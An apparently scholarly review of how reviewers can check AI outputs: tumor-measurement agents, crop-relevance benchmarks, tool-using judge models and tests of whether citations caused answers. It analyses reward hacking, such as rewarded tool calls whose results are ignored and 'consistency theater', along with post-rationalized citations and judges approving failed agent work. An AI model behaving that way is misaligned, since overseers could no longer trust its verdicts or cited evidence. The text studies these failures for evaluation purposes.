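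Converting a measurement from pixels to millimeters requires the pixel size. If a mask has 400 pixels and each pixel is 0.7 mm wide and high, the area is 400 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 196 mm². A longest line of 30 pixels is 30 × 0.7 = 21 mm. If the program wrongly takes each pixel to be 1 mm wide and high, the same mask gives 400 mm² and 30 mm. A reader who saw only "30 mm" would have no sign of the mistake. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists other errors that can go unnoticed when only a number is reported: the system may choose the wrong tool or settings, accept a flawed mask, or measure the wrong series of images.

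*LesionAgent* (Rokuss, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that follows tumors across a cancer patient's CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, and displays the material behind its numbers. A language model decides which spots are tumors and calls specialized models to outline them. Ordinary code then measures the outlines and applies RECIST, a clinical guideline that adds up the diameters of up to five tumors. A scan counts as progression if, for example, this sum has grown by at least 20% and at least 5 mm from its smallest earlier value. Accuracy was 95% when code assigned the RECIST category, such as progression, and 79% when the language model assigned it using the same tumors.

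In one case, a segmentation model included a blood vessel in a tumor's mask, which put the tumor's measured length off by 9.3 mm. LesionAgent routinely has another model outline each tumor, and when the two lengths differ by more than 5 mm or 30%, whichever is larger, the language model compares the masks side by side. Here it chose the other mask, and the error fell to 1.4 mm. A 9.3 mm error can change a patient's category. If the smallest earlier sum was 40 mm, an overestimate of that size would make unchanged tumors look as if they had progressed.

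The system's reading application shows one panel for each visit and outlines a given tumor in the same color in every panel. It draws the tumor's long and short axes, lists every tool call, and lets a clinician correct a mask. To check a reported diameter, a reviewer needs to see at least the following:

- The boundary, drawn on the scan. For a three-dimensional object, one slice may not be enough, because the mask can spill into a neighboring structure a few slices away.
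- The scale, with the scan and slice that the measurement came from.
- The method. RECIST uses the short axis for lymph nodes, so one mask can yield two different correct diameters. The guideline also assigns 5 mm to a target tumor that is too small to measure, a value that nobody measured.
- The same object at earlier visits. In another case, the tracking models outlined a different structure without any warning, and the language model found the real tumor 30 mm away.

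*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) adds that a report should record where each measurement came from, because a model-generated mask and a radiologist-approved value are not equally strong evidence.

Outlines do not help a reviewer notice a tumor that the system missed. In a comparison on chest scans, LesionAgent found 67% of lung nodules at least 10 mm long, while radiologists found 83%. Rokuss and colleagues warn that a report that looks complete can lead people to rely on it too much, and they have not yet tested how much clinicians improve the readings.

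Visible marks let experts settle disagreements about measurements. In *Artificial intelligence automation of echocardiographic measurements*, Sahashi, Ieki and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark and measure structures on ultrasound images of the heart. Two cardiologists then reviewed 180 images from the 10% of cases where the model and the original sonographer differed most. They preferred the sonographer's marks in 50.6% of the images and the model's in 11.1%. They found both acceptable in 30.0%, and the other 8.3% were too poor to measure. From the two numbers alone, the cardiologists would have known only that the measurements differed.

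The model's average accuracy would not have helped them much either. Sahashi and colleagues report an overall R² of 0.967, where 1 would mean the model's values account for all the variation in the sonographers'. That figure pools 18 kinds of measurement, some in centimeters and others in the hundreds of centimeters per second, so much of it probably comes from the differences between kinds. For the width of the ascending aorta alone, R² was 0.27.

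### Whether a crop contains the target

A measurement can be wrong because of its boundary or scale, and a crop can simply show the wrong part of the picture. Hou and colleagues tested for this second problem on V*. For each question a model had answered correctly, they gave GPT-4o the question and the model's crops, and GPT-4o judged whether each crop included the object or region the question was about. An answer passed if at least one crop did. DeepEyes had a relevant crop for 57% of its correct answers, and Pixel-Reasoner for 43%.

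This measures whether the crop is relevant, although Hou and colleagues call it faithfulness, so a pass does not show that the model used the crop. An irrelevant crop does not prove that the model guessed, either. The model may have picked up cues from the wording of the answer options, as Hou and colleagues suggest, but it also has the whole photograph in its input and may have recognized the object there.

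The test is also lenient in some ways. A model still passes if four of its five crops miss, or if it crops only one of the two objects it has to compare. Because the test leaves out wrong answers, it cannot show how often a model finds the right region and then misreads it.

### ViEBench

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the wrong answers. Its benchmark, ViEBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images. For each question, an annotator drew a box around the smallest region needed to answer it. Half the questions test perception, which requires only recognizing a detail. The other half test reasoning, which also requires background knowledge and several steps of inference. The boxes cover an average of 0.32% of the image for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions.

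Li and colleagues compare each crop with the expert's box by a measure called intersection over area (IoA):

IoA = the larger of (overlap ÷ area of the expert's box) and (overlap ÷ area of the crop)

A crop counts as being on the right region if its IoA is above 0.5. Suppose the expert's box is 40 by 50 pixels, an area of 2,000, and the model's crop is 200 by 100 pixels, an area of 20,000. If they share 1,500 pixels, the overlap is 1,500/2,000 = 0.75 of the expert's box and 1,500/20,000 = 0.075 of the crop. The IoA is the larger of these, 0.75, so the crop passes. Intersection over union, the usual measure in object detection, divides the overlap by the total area the two rectangles cover together. It would score the crop low, at 1,500/20,500 or about 0.07, for including surroundings that may help a reader. Rodriguez and Rohrbach avoid this measure for similar reasons and require only that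 the crop cover at least 0.75 of the expert's box.

Taking the larger fraction creates two loopholes. A crop of the entire image scores 1 because it contains the whole expert box. A 10-by-10 crop inside the box also scores 1, because all of it overlaps, although it shows only 5% of the evidence. One remedy is to report crop size next to coverage, as *InSight-doc* (2026) does for a set of training examples about long documents. In 85% of the examples with crops and marked evidence, the crops covered at least half of an evidence box, and on average they took up only 14.5% of the page, so the coverage did not come from cropping nearly everything.

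Sorting the answers by IoA result and by whether they are correct gives four groups. Each table entry gives the share for perception questions, then the share for reasoning questions.

| Model | Right region, right answer | Right region, wrong answer | Wrong region, right answer | Wrong region, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 41% / 27% | 3% / 13% | 38% / 33% | 18% / 27% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 54% / 40% | 12% / 23% | 24% / 23% | 11% / 15% |
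| Mini-o3 | 65% / 47% | 10% / 28% | 8% / 11% | 17% / 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71% / 56% | 4% / 13% | 9% / 17% | 16% / 15% |

The best case for a reviewer is a right answer with a crop of the right region, because the reviewer can confirm the answer by looking at the crop. When the region is right but the answer is wrong, the crop can expose the mistake. For example, Pixel-Reasoner cropped the correct child in one picture but described the child as sitting instead of standing. When the answer is right but the region is wrong, the reviewer can't use the crop to confirm the answer. Another model, Thyme, correctly named the color of a child's hat after cropping irrelevant background. When both are wrong, the reviewer can at least see that the crop doesn't show what the question is about.

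Mini-o3 sometimes found the right evidence but still answered wrongly. It cropped the right region about three quarters of the time, whether or not the question required reasoning. When the crop was right, the answer was wrong 10% of the time on questions that didn't require reasoning and 28% of the time on those that did. DeepEyes made a crop for every question, but on reasoning questions, 33 of its 60 correct answers came with a crop of the wrong region.

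Li and colleagues made the evidence tiny so that models would have to zoom in, but many questions could be answered without zooming. InternVL3, which has no crop tool, got 75% of the perception questions right, more than Mini-o3 did with one. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses among the options, but the result makes it less surprising that a model can crop the wrong place and still answer correctly.

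Li and colleagues report that Thyme gave right answers with the wrong region in 57% of reasoning cases, and conclude that its tool calls often produce redundant crops. But Thyme called a tool on only seven of the 100 reasoning questions, and its percentages match fractions of seven, so the 57% appears to be four cases out of seven.

The two tests also rank DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner in opposite orders. Among correct answers to ViEBench's perception questions, DeepEyes cropped the right region in 52% (41 of 79) and Pixel-Reasoner in 69% (54 of 78). On V*, Hou and colleagues had found 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. The tests use different images and different rules. A judge model may reject a large crop in which the object is hard to make out, while IoA accepts any crop that contains most of the expert's box. A relevance rate therefore applies to one set of images under one rule,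 and is weak evidence of which model crops better in general.

The drop in scores from requiring correct evidence also varies greatly between tasks. In *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), models search complete medical scans and must submit evidence, such as a tumor's coordinates, along with their answers. Under the strict score, an answer gets zero if its evidence fails an automatic check. On brain scans, where the tumor is relatively easy to spot, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 with or without this requirement. On lung scans, the requirement lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.55 to 0.03. Segmentation tools sometimes helped when a single call was enough, but the models remained unreliable when they had to choose the inputs and check intermediate results over several steps.

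## Judge models that gather evidence before scoring

Judge models can use searches, image crops and programs to check other models' answers. Developers rely on judges to rank answers and train new models, often without a person reading each verdict. A judge that sees only the answers may prefer one that is fluent but wrong. Ding and colleagues built ARM-Thinker, the judge that found the zip code on page 5, to fix this weakness.

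### ARM-Thinker's loop and tools

ARM-Thinker is a trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It works in a loop of thinking, acting and observing, in which it writes a thought, then either calls one tool or gives its verdict. After a tool call, the result is added to the model's input and the loop repeats. Each answer and image has a label so that later calls can refer to it. The tools fall into three families.

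- Text checks: 19 small programs test an answer against a formal requirement, such as a word count, a keyword or a number of decimal places. Each returns only "True" or "False".
- Image zoom: the model names an image and gives the corners of a rectangle on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so it doesn't need to know the image's size in pixels. If the rectangle is under 28 pixels wide or high, the tool expands it around its center. The crop can therefore show more than the model asked for.
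- Page retrieval: one tool searches a document for a phrase, and another returns a page by its number. The model often searches first and then opens single pages.

*VR-Thinker* describes a similar judge for the output of visual generators. The judge fetches visual evidence while it reasons, because loading everything at the start limits how many frames fit.

To train a judge, developers need pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Most of the datasets that Ding and colleagues used for tool tasks had only correct answers, so the team asked GPT-4o-mini to write flawed alternatives. They discarded pairs that the base model judged correctly in all five attempts. Stronger models then judged the remaining pairs with the tools, and the team kept the runs that had the right format, the right verdict and a successful tool call.

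The base model first learned to imitate such runs. For this stage, Ding and colleagues list about 40,000 examples of general preferences, 4,000 of image zoom, and 1,000 each of text checks and page retrieval. The model then went through reinforcement learning on about 20,000 image questions and 4,000 document questions. Ding and colleagues say that ARM-Thinker learned to use tools through rewards, without explicit tool-use supervision, but this is hard to reconcile with the thousands of tool-use examples in the first stage.

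### The two-stage reward

The reward has four parts: *F* for following the required format, *T* for trying a tool, *A* for a right verdict, and *S* for a right verdict with a successful tool call. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the verdict doesn't matter:

reward = *F* + *T* if the judge calls at least one tool, and *F* otherwise

The second stage has three cases:

- *F* + *T* if the verdict is wrong and the judge called a tool
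- *F* + *A* if the verdict is right but no call succeeded
- *F* + *A* + *S* if the verdict is right and at least one call succeeded

Ding and colleagues describe *S* as credit for tool use that "directly contributes to a correct prediction", but the formula requires only that the verdict is right and that some call succeeded. Neither the paper nor its supplement defines success. The supplement describes error messages for missing pages and unknown image names, so a successful call is probably one that returned no error. A judge that could give the zip code without tools would then earn *S* by retrieving five pages and not using them.

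As an example with invented values, suppose *T* is 0.2, *A* is 1 and *S* is 0.5, and the judge tries one question four times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for the four attempts. All four earn the same *F*, so *F* cancels out, and the other rewards average 1.05.

| Attempt | Reward without *F* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the right page and reads the answer there | 1.5 | +0.45 |
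| Knows the answer, retrieves pages and ignores them | 1.5 | +0.45 |
| Knows the answer and calls no tool | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| Retrieves a page, misreads it and picks the wrong answer | 0.2 | −0.85 |

Training reinforces searches whose results the judge ignores as much as searches whose results it uses, and slightly discourages correct verdicts reached without a search. A reviewer might still benefit from the ignored pages if one of them happens to support the verdict, but the judge would earn the same bonus for retrieving five irrelevant pages.

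Ding and colleagues compared this two-stage reward with two simpler ones. A judge rewarded only for accuracy and format made about 0.7 tool calls per question and reached 77.5% accuracy. A judge that also got a fixed bonus for any tool use made about 1.15 calls and reached 78.5%. The judge trained with the two-stage reward was the most accurate and made about 1.12 calls, with the number falling slightly late in training. Ding and colleagues take this as the key evidence that the judge learned to call tools only when they help. The evidence is weak, because 1.12 is almost the same as 1.15 and a call rate doesn't show which calls were useful.

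### How much the tools add

Ding and colleagues built ARMBench-VL, a benchmark with 1,499 items, to test judges that can use tools. It has 550 items about small details in images, 460 about long documents and 489 about following instructions. One instruction item asks whether a story has between 120 and 150 words, as the user requested. For the image and document items, a large model expanded the known correct answer into a longer response and wrote incorrect ones of similar style and length.

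The next table compares the base model and ARM-Thinker with tools off and on. In V* and the two versions of HR-Bench, the model answers questions about high-resolution images rather than judging answers.

| Benchmark | Base model, tools off | Base model, tools on | ARM-Thinker, tools off | ARM-Thinker, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL | 46.1 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| V* | 75.4 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
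| HR-Bench 4K | 69.1 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 64.6 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 73.7 |

The base model did worse on every test when given tools. Training raised ARM-Thinker's ARMBench-VL score by 18.5 points, and 13.1 of those points remained when the tools were off. The paper calls ARM-Thinker without tools "comparable" to the base model, which understates the difference. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to judge better in general. ARM-Thinker also gained 12.5 points on RewardBench-2, a text-only benchmark where zooming and page retrieval don't help.

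The other 5.4 points are only a rough measure of what the tools contribute. ARM-Thinker was trained to judge with tools, so testing it without them may have put it at a disadvantage. A fairer test would compare it with a second judge trained on the same data without tools.

The gains also differ by task. ARM-Thinker's score rose from 45.4 to 73.8 on instructions, from 51.8 to 67.6 on image details, and from 41.1 to 52.4 on long documents. Every document item has two possible verdicts, so guessing would score about 50. ARM-Thinker therefore does barely better than chance on the kind of task in the zip code example, where GPT-4o scored 58.7. Long documents had the smallest gain on ARMBench-VL, although the paper's introduction lists them among the areas with the largest gains.

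Poor legibility may be one reason for the low document score. The search tool shrinks each page to at most 1,120 pixels on its longer side, joins up to five pages into one picture, and shrinks the combined picture again if it is too large. The search may also miss the right page, and the published scores don't separate the two problems.

### Running code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges on the same data with and without a tool. Their system, TIR-Judge, judges text and has one tool, a Python interpreter. The judge writes a program, the interpreter runs it, and the judge continues with the output available to it.

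In one example from the TIR-Judge paper, a user asks for a letter to a friend, written in English and entirely in capitals, with the letter "o" appearing at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a program to count the o's and check for capitals. The program found 58 in response A, which was all in capitals, and 60 in response B, which was not, and the judge chose A. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was trained from, counted without a program and got 23 for A and 20 for B, yet it preferred B for supposedly containing more.

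A reviewer can rerun such a program, so its output is strong evidence for whatever the program tests, but they still have to read the code to see what that is. The program in this example didn't test whether the letters were in English. Xu and colleagues also tell the judge that each program runs independently, so a program presumably has to include its own copy of the text. If the judge copied the text incompletely, the count would be wrong even if the code were correct.

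The reward gives full credit only to a right verdict reached cleanly:

reward = *C* × (0.1 + 0.9 × *V*)

*C* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. *V* is 1 if the output has the required format and the judge ran no more than three programs, all without errors. A wrong verdict earns 0, a right verdict with faulty code earns 0.1, and a right verdict that also meets the conditions for *V* earns 1. On safety and general helpfulness questions, *V* is 1 only if the output has the required format and the judge ran no code. Unlike ARM-Thinker's reward, this one includes no bonus for using a tool, so the judge has no reason to run a pointless program. Where code is allowed, though, a pointless program that runs without errors doesn't lower the reward.

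Xu and colleagues trained two versions of their judge on about 26,000 preference pairs. One first imitated about 10,000 successful runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned only from its own successful runs, in repeated rounds of reinforcement learning and imitation. When several of its runs succeeded on a question, the team kept only one, preferring runs that were short or made few tool calls.

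They tested the judges on PPE Correctness, where a judge has to find the correct one of two answers.

| Starting model | Untrained, no code | Untrained, with code | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |

As with ARM-Thinker, access to a tool helped little without training. When Xu and colleagues trained judges on the same data without code execution, the judges were less accurate on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison is better evidence for the value of a tool than ARM-Thinker's ablation, because the judges without code had never learned to depend on it.

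Code doesn't help with facts that a program can't compute. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored 84.1 on mathematics, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 74.9. On factual questions it scored 64.8, behind Claude Opus 4 at 82.7.

### Searching outside sources

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a judge access to outside sources. The 7-billion-parameter judge, OpenRM, can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers when comparing two long answers.

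To get training pairs without human labels, Hu and colleagues had a language model write a question about a document. The same model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without, and they treated the answer written with the document as the better one. They made over 27,000 training pairs this way.

The reward is 1 for a right verdict, plus 0.5 if the judge also chose an appropriate search tool, and 0 for a wrong verdict. When Hu and colleagues removed the extra 0.5, the judge mostly stopped searching and answered directly, which they call "lazy searching". When they rewarded searches even if the verdict was wrong, the judge searched far too often. ARM-Thinker's second-stage reward also gives *T* for a tool call when the verdict is wrong, so it may encourage too many tool calls.

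OpenRM picked the intended answer 91.3% of the time on new questions made in the same way. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 63.2% of the time with search and 58.3% without it. RM-R1, a judge without tools, scored 54.2%, or 68.0% after training on the same pairs.

Some of OpenRM's lead may come from learning how this test was made. The test labels an answer "better" only because its writer had the document, and answers written from a document may have a recognizable style. RM-R1's improvement shows that a judge can learn part of the difference without searching. Some of the labels also look doubtful. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 without search agreed with the labels only 33% of the time, well below chance, so it regularly preferred the answers written without a document. On two established benchmarks, OpenRM averaged 78.5%, almost the same as the 78.1% of RRM-7B, a judge without tools, though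 RRM-7B had about fifteen times as much training data.

One of the paper's success stories shows how little a search can contribute. The question is how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. Answer A is a narrative that includes a mention of a soup of supposedly Ottoman origin, and Answer B is a numbered list of five influences. Before searching, OpenRM writes that A is more detailed. It then searches Wikipedia for foreign influences on Romanian culture, retrieves text about Slavic influences, writes that this text is consistent with A, and chooses A.

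The returned text is on topic, but it doesn't confirm the claim about the soup or reveal an error in B. OpenRM had also favored A from the start, for a reason that needed no search. This could well be post-rationalization, but we can't tell from the record alone. OpenRM would receive the full reward of 1.5 either way, if Wikipedia counted as the appropriate tool.

### Inspecting what an agent did

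A judge may also have to decide whether an agent completed a task, such as reorganizing a folder or editing a spreadsheet. The transcript of the agent's actions may not show this, because a reasonable command can still produce the wrong file. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do better when they can inspect the result.

The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts, each labeled a success or a failure. In search answers, each item has its own label. For file, database and office tasks, software replays the agent's actions to restore the final state, and the judge can then open files, query the database or look at the screen. For search tasks, the judge gets a web browser.

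Shi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of approved attempts that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful attempts that the judge approved).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the table, the first number in each pair is for a judge that only read the transcript, and the second is for the same model with tools.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
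|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 / 65.9 | 63.7 / 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 / 75.7 | 62.9 / 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 / 67.5 | 60.3 / 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 / 67.3 | 66.3 / 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 / 76.3 | 58.4 / 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 / 72.2 | 69.8 / 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 / 81.9 | 70.1 / 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 / 72.4 | 64.5 / 77.3 |

Inspection improved every score, by about 13 points on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools also beat the best judge that only read transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 75.1, but GPT-5 mini with tools did not. The gains for individual office programs are uncertain, because there were only 24 attempts with text documents and 42 with presentations. In a smaller test of four other models, tools helped in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

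F1 can hide how often a judge approves failed work, the error that matters most to an overseer. The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file attempts succeeded and 71 failed. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly rejected only 5 of the successes, down from about 18, but it still approved 35 of the failures, nearly the same number as before. A judge that approved every file attempt without reading anything would have an F1 of 62.0, higher than either model scored from transcripts. GPT-5 mini, however, became stricter about spreadsheets, where its approval rate for failed attempts fell from 37% to 9%.

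Most of the remaining errors happened after the judge had obtained evidence. Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's errors into missing tool calls, wrong tools, misread tool output and wrong reasoning from correct evidence. In the model's standard mode, the last two categories accounted for at least 78% of the errors on every type of task. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 72.4 at low reasoning effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high.

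In one of their examples, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but the agent moved only one file from each pair. The judge read the files, identified seven pairs and correctly found that one copy of each had not been moved. It considered the stricter reading of the task, under which the agent had failed, but approved the work as "defensible". A person who read the judge's findings would have the evidence needed to overrule it.

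In another case, an agent failed to rename a file as the task required. The judge searched for the new name, found nothing and wrote that the agent had not created the file, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect a technical fault, such as software extracting the verdict from the wrong part of the output. A reviewer could also have caught this mistake by comparing the verdict with the evidence.

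### Writing observations without retrieving anything

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, describe a judge that compares answers containing images but has no tools. The judge, also called MJ1, has to describe the images before it scores anything. Kumar and colleagues chose this order because models pay less attention to an image as they write more text. MJ1 works through five steps:

1. It describes each image.
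2. It lists the claims that each answer makes.
3. It compares the claims with its descriptions.
4. It assesses both answers against a list of criteria.
5. It gives each answer a different score from 1 to 10.

This structure helps a little even without training. On 500 image-editing comparisons, the base model's accuracy rose from 62.4% with open-ended reasoning to 66.2% with the five steps. On 500 visual reasoning comparisons, it rose from 53.4% to 55.1%.

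In training, the judge receives up to 0.2 points for format, 1 for the right verdict and 1 for consistency. To measure consistency, software swaps the two answers and all references to them in the judge's descriptions, claims and comparisons. It deletes the assessment and scores, and the judge writes these again. The judge receives the consistency point if it still prefers the same answer in its new position. Before the team added this reward, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it picked each nearly equally often.

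The trained judge reached 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for its base model and 76.3% for the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. A judge can become this accurate without retrieving anything, so higher accuracy alone isn't a reason to require tools. The argument for tools depends more on what people can check.

MJ1's judge writes the descriptions that serve as its evidence, and the consistency reward doesn't test whether they are true. Suppose the judge wrongly writes that the dog in answer A's image has five legs. After the swap, the same false description is applied to answer B's image. If the judge switches its preference from B to A, it earns the consistency reward, although both descriptions are false. Only the reward for the right verdict might penalize the error, and only if the error changes the verdict. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle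 engage in "consistency theater", writing coherent text that has nothing to do with the image.

They also tested how much the images matter by giving the untrained base model real images, images from other questions, or a blank gray square. Consistency was highest with real images, lower with the gray square and lowest with the wrong images. Accuracy fell close to chance in both altered conditions. This is good evidence that the base model used the images when it followed the five steps. Kumar and colleagues don't report the same test for the trained judge, which might have learned shortcuts from its reward.

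### What a reviewer can check

None of these training rewards requires the judge to state in its verdict which evidence it relied on. ARM-Thinker's final output, for example, identifies only which answer is better. A reviewer has to search the judge's reasoning and tool calls for the page or crop that mattered. What the reviewer can confirm from there depends on the judge's design.

| Judge | Material to inspect | What a reviewer can confirm | What remains uncertain |
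|---|---|---|---|
| ARM-Thinker | Pages, crops and results of text checks | Whether a page or crop shows the fact in question | Whether it affected the verdict, and what the other pages say |
| TIR-Judge | Programs and their output | Whether the code tests the right thing and gives the same result again | Whether the answer meets requirements that the code didn't test |
| OpenRM | Search phrases and returned passages | Whether the passages support claims in the answers | Whether claims it never searched for are true |
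| Judges in *AJ-Bench* | Files, database records, screens and web pages | Whether the agent left the result that the judge describes | Whether there are faults in places the judge didn't inspect |
| MJ1 | The judge's own descriptions of the images | Whether each description is true, by looking at the image | Whether the judge took the description from the image |

MJ1's descriptions can still save a reviewer some work, because someone who reads "the dog has five legs" knows where to look. But the reviewer can't treat that sentence as independent confirmation, the way they could treat an image crop of the dog.

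Tool results are also easier to check when they include more detail. When ARM-Thinker checks the length of a story, the tool returns "False" without the number of words, so a reviewer has to count them to find out how far the story exceeded the limit. TIR-Judge's program printed the number of o's in each letter, 58 and 60, next to the result of the test for capitals. A reviewer can see from this output that both letters had enough o's and that response B failed only because it was not all in capitals.

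## Testing whether a cited passage produced the answer

A reviewer who opens page 5 can see that it gives the zip code 89706, but not whether the judge took the number from there. To find out, researchers have to alter the model's input and see whether its output changes. Some add text that should make no difference, and others remove the text the answer supposedly came from.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited passage was retrieved, supports the answer and had a causal effect on it. They looked for testable consequences of faithfulness. One is that adding irrelevant material to the input should not change a citation if the answer stays the same.

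### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The model received five passages per question and marked the exact words in its answer that each citation covered, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers then copied one of these phrases to the end of another passage and ran the model again. Adding "Emperor penguin" to a passage gives no information about which penguin is the largest, so if the model then cites that passage for the answer, it has probably just matched the words.

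When the phrase was planted in a random passage, the model cited that passage for the statement in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had rated relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for a different statement.

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation in whichever of the three placements was most likely to prompt one. It seems to count only runs in which the new answer repeated the phrase, which were 63–70% of the total. Ordinary documents don't have pieces of the answer pasted onto them, so 57% is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized.

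### The no-planting control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarizes an episode of a Batman television series and mentions neither Ledger nor the film. After Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its input.

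A raw count of such cases can't show how many citations the planted words caused, because a model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each run with a control run that had the same passages but no planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

They calculated this over claims, each made up of one sentence of an answer and its citation. The planted words were the four consecutive words in the claim that had the most characters in total. To score a run, software found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original claim, then checked whether that sentence cited the altered passage.

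For the main measure, the words were planted in a passage that the model had received but not cited. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims. Without the planted words, it cited it for none, so the attributable rate is 52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0%. The second count is zero by design, because deleting the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the model's settings make it repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for the claim.

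| Dataset | Source of the passages | With planted words | Without | Attributable rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52/371 | 0/371 | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29/319 | 0/319 | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64/433 | 0/433 | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25/864 | 0/864 | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the rate on Wikipedia questions as roughly one citation in seven. That fits two of the three datasets, but the combined rate for all three is 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower. Its passages are web text and its answers are longer, and the study's results don't show which difference explains the lower rate. A rate from one dataset is therefore a poor description of a model in general.

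The control made the biggest difference when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The control rate was 100%, because they had selected only passages that the model already cited. With the words planted, the model cited the passage anywhere in the answer in 79–90% of cases, which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control. On Natural Questions, the attributable rate is 58/69 − 69/69 = −15.9%, so planting the words made the model less likely to cite the passage.

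Counting only citations attached to the claim itself gives positive rates of 10.6% to 19.7%. Three of the four datasets have too few questions for a reliable estimate. This correction doesn't by itself undermine the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for similar passages, because they checked whether the model cited the passage for the planted phrase.

A third version of the test replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and planted the words there. Because this makes two changes at once, the control rate had to come from new runs. Across all the models in the study, that rate was 17 of 7,625 claims, or 0.2%.

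### What a moved citation shows

The Ledger case doesn't establish Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that planting four words made the model "cite a source it did not use". With those words added, passage 4 contains much of the answer's wording, and the model may have drawn on it when it wrote the second answer. The prompt also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model couldn't cite both passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage might count as obeying the instruction to answer only from the passages, but they haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits.

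The change in citation also doesn't show that the original one was unfaithful, since the model may well have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 the first time. But passage 1 was the better source in both runs, so the case does show that shared wording can outweigh meaning when a model chooses a citation. That alone makes citations weaker evidence of where an answer came from. However, the planted words always came at the end of a passage, so their position may explain some of the effect.

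### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The agents' rewards came mainly from checking their final answers, although R-Search also received rewards for steps in its searches. None of the rewards depended on whether a citation pointed to the passage that produced the answer.

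| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

A lower rate is better, and no agent's rate was reliably lower than the base model's. Only one of the 12 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In that case, R-Search's rate on RAGTruth was 3.0 percentage points higher than the base model's (95% interval, 1.2 to 4.8).

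Khan and Bhuyan estimate that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, so its results rule out a large improvement but not a smaller, useful one. On Natural Questions, where the base model's rate was 14%, the study could easily have missed a drop to 10%. The estimates are more precise on RAGTruth, but the base rate of 2.9% left little room for improvement.

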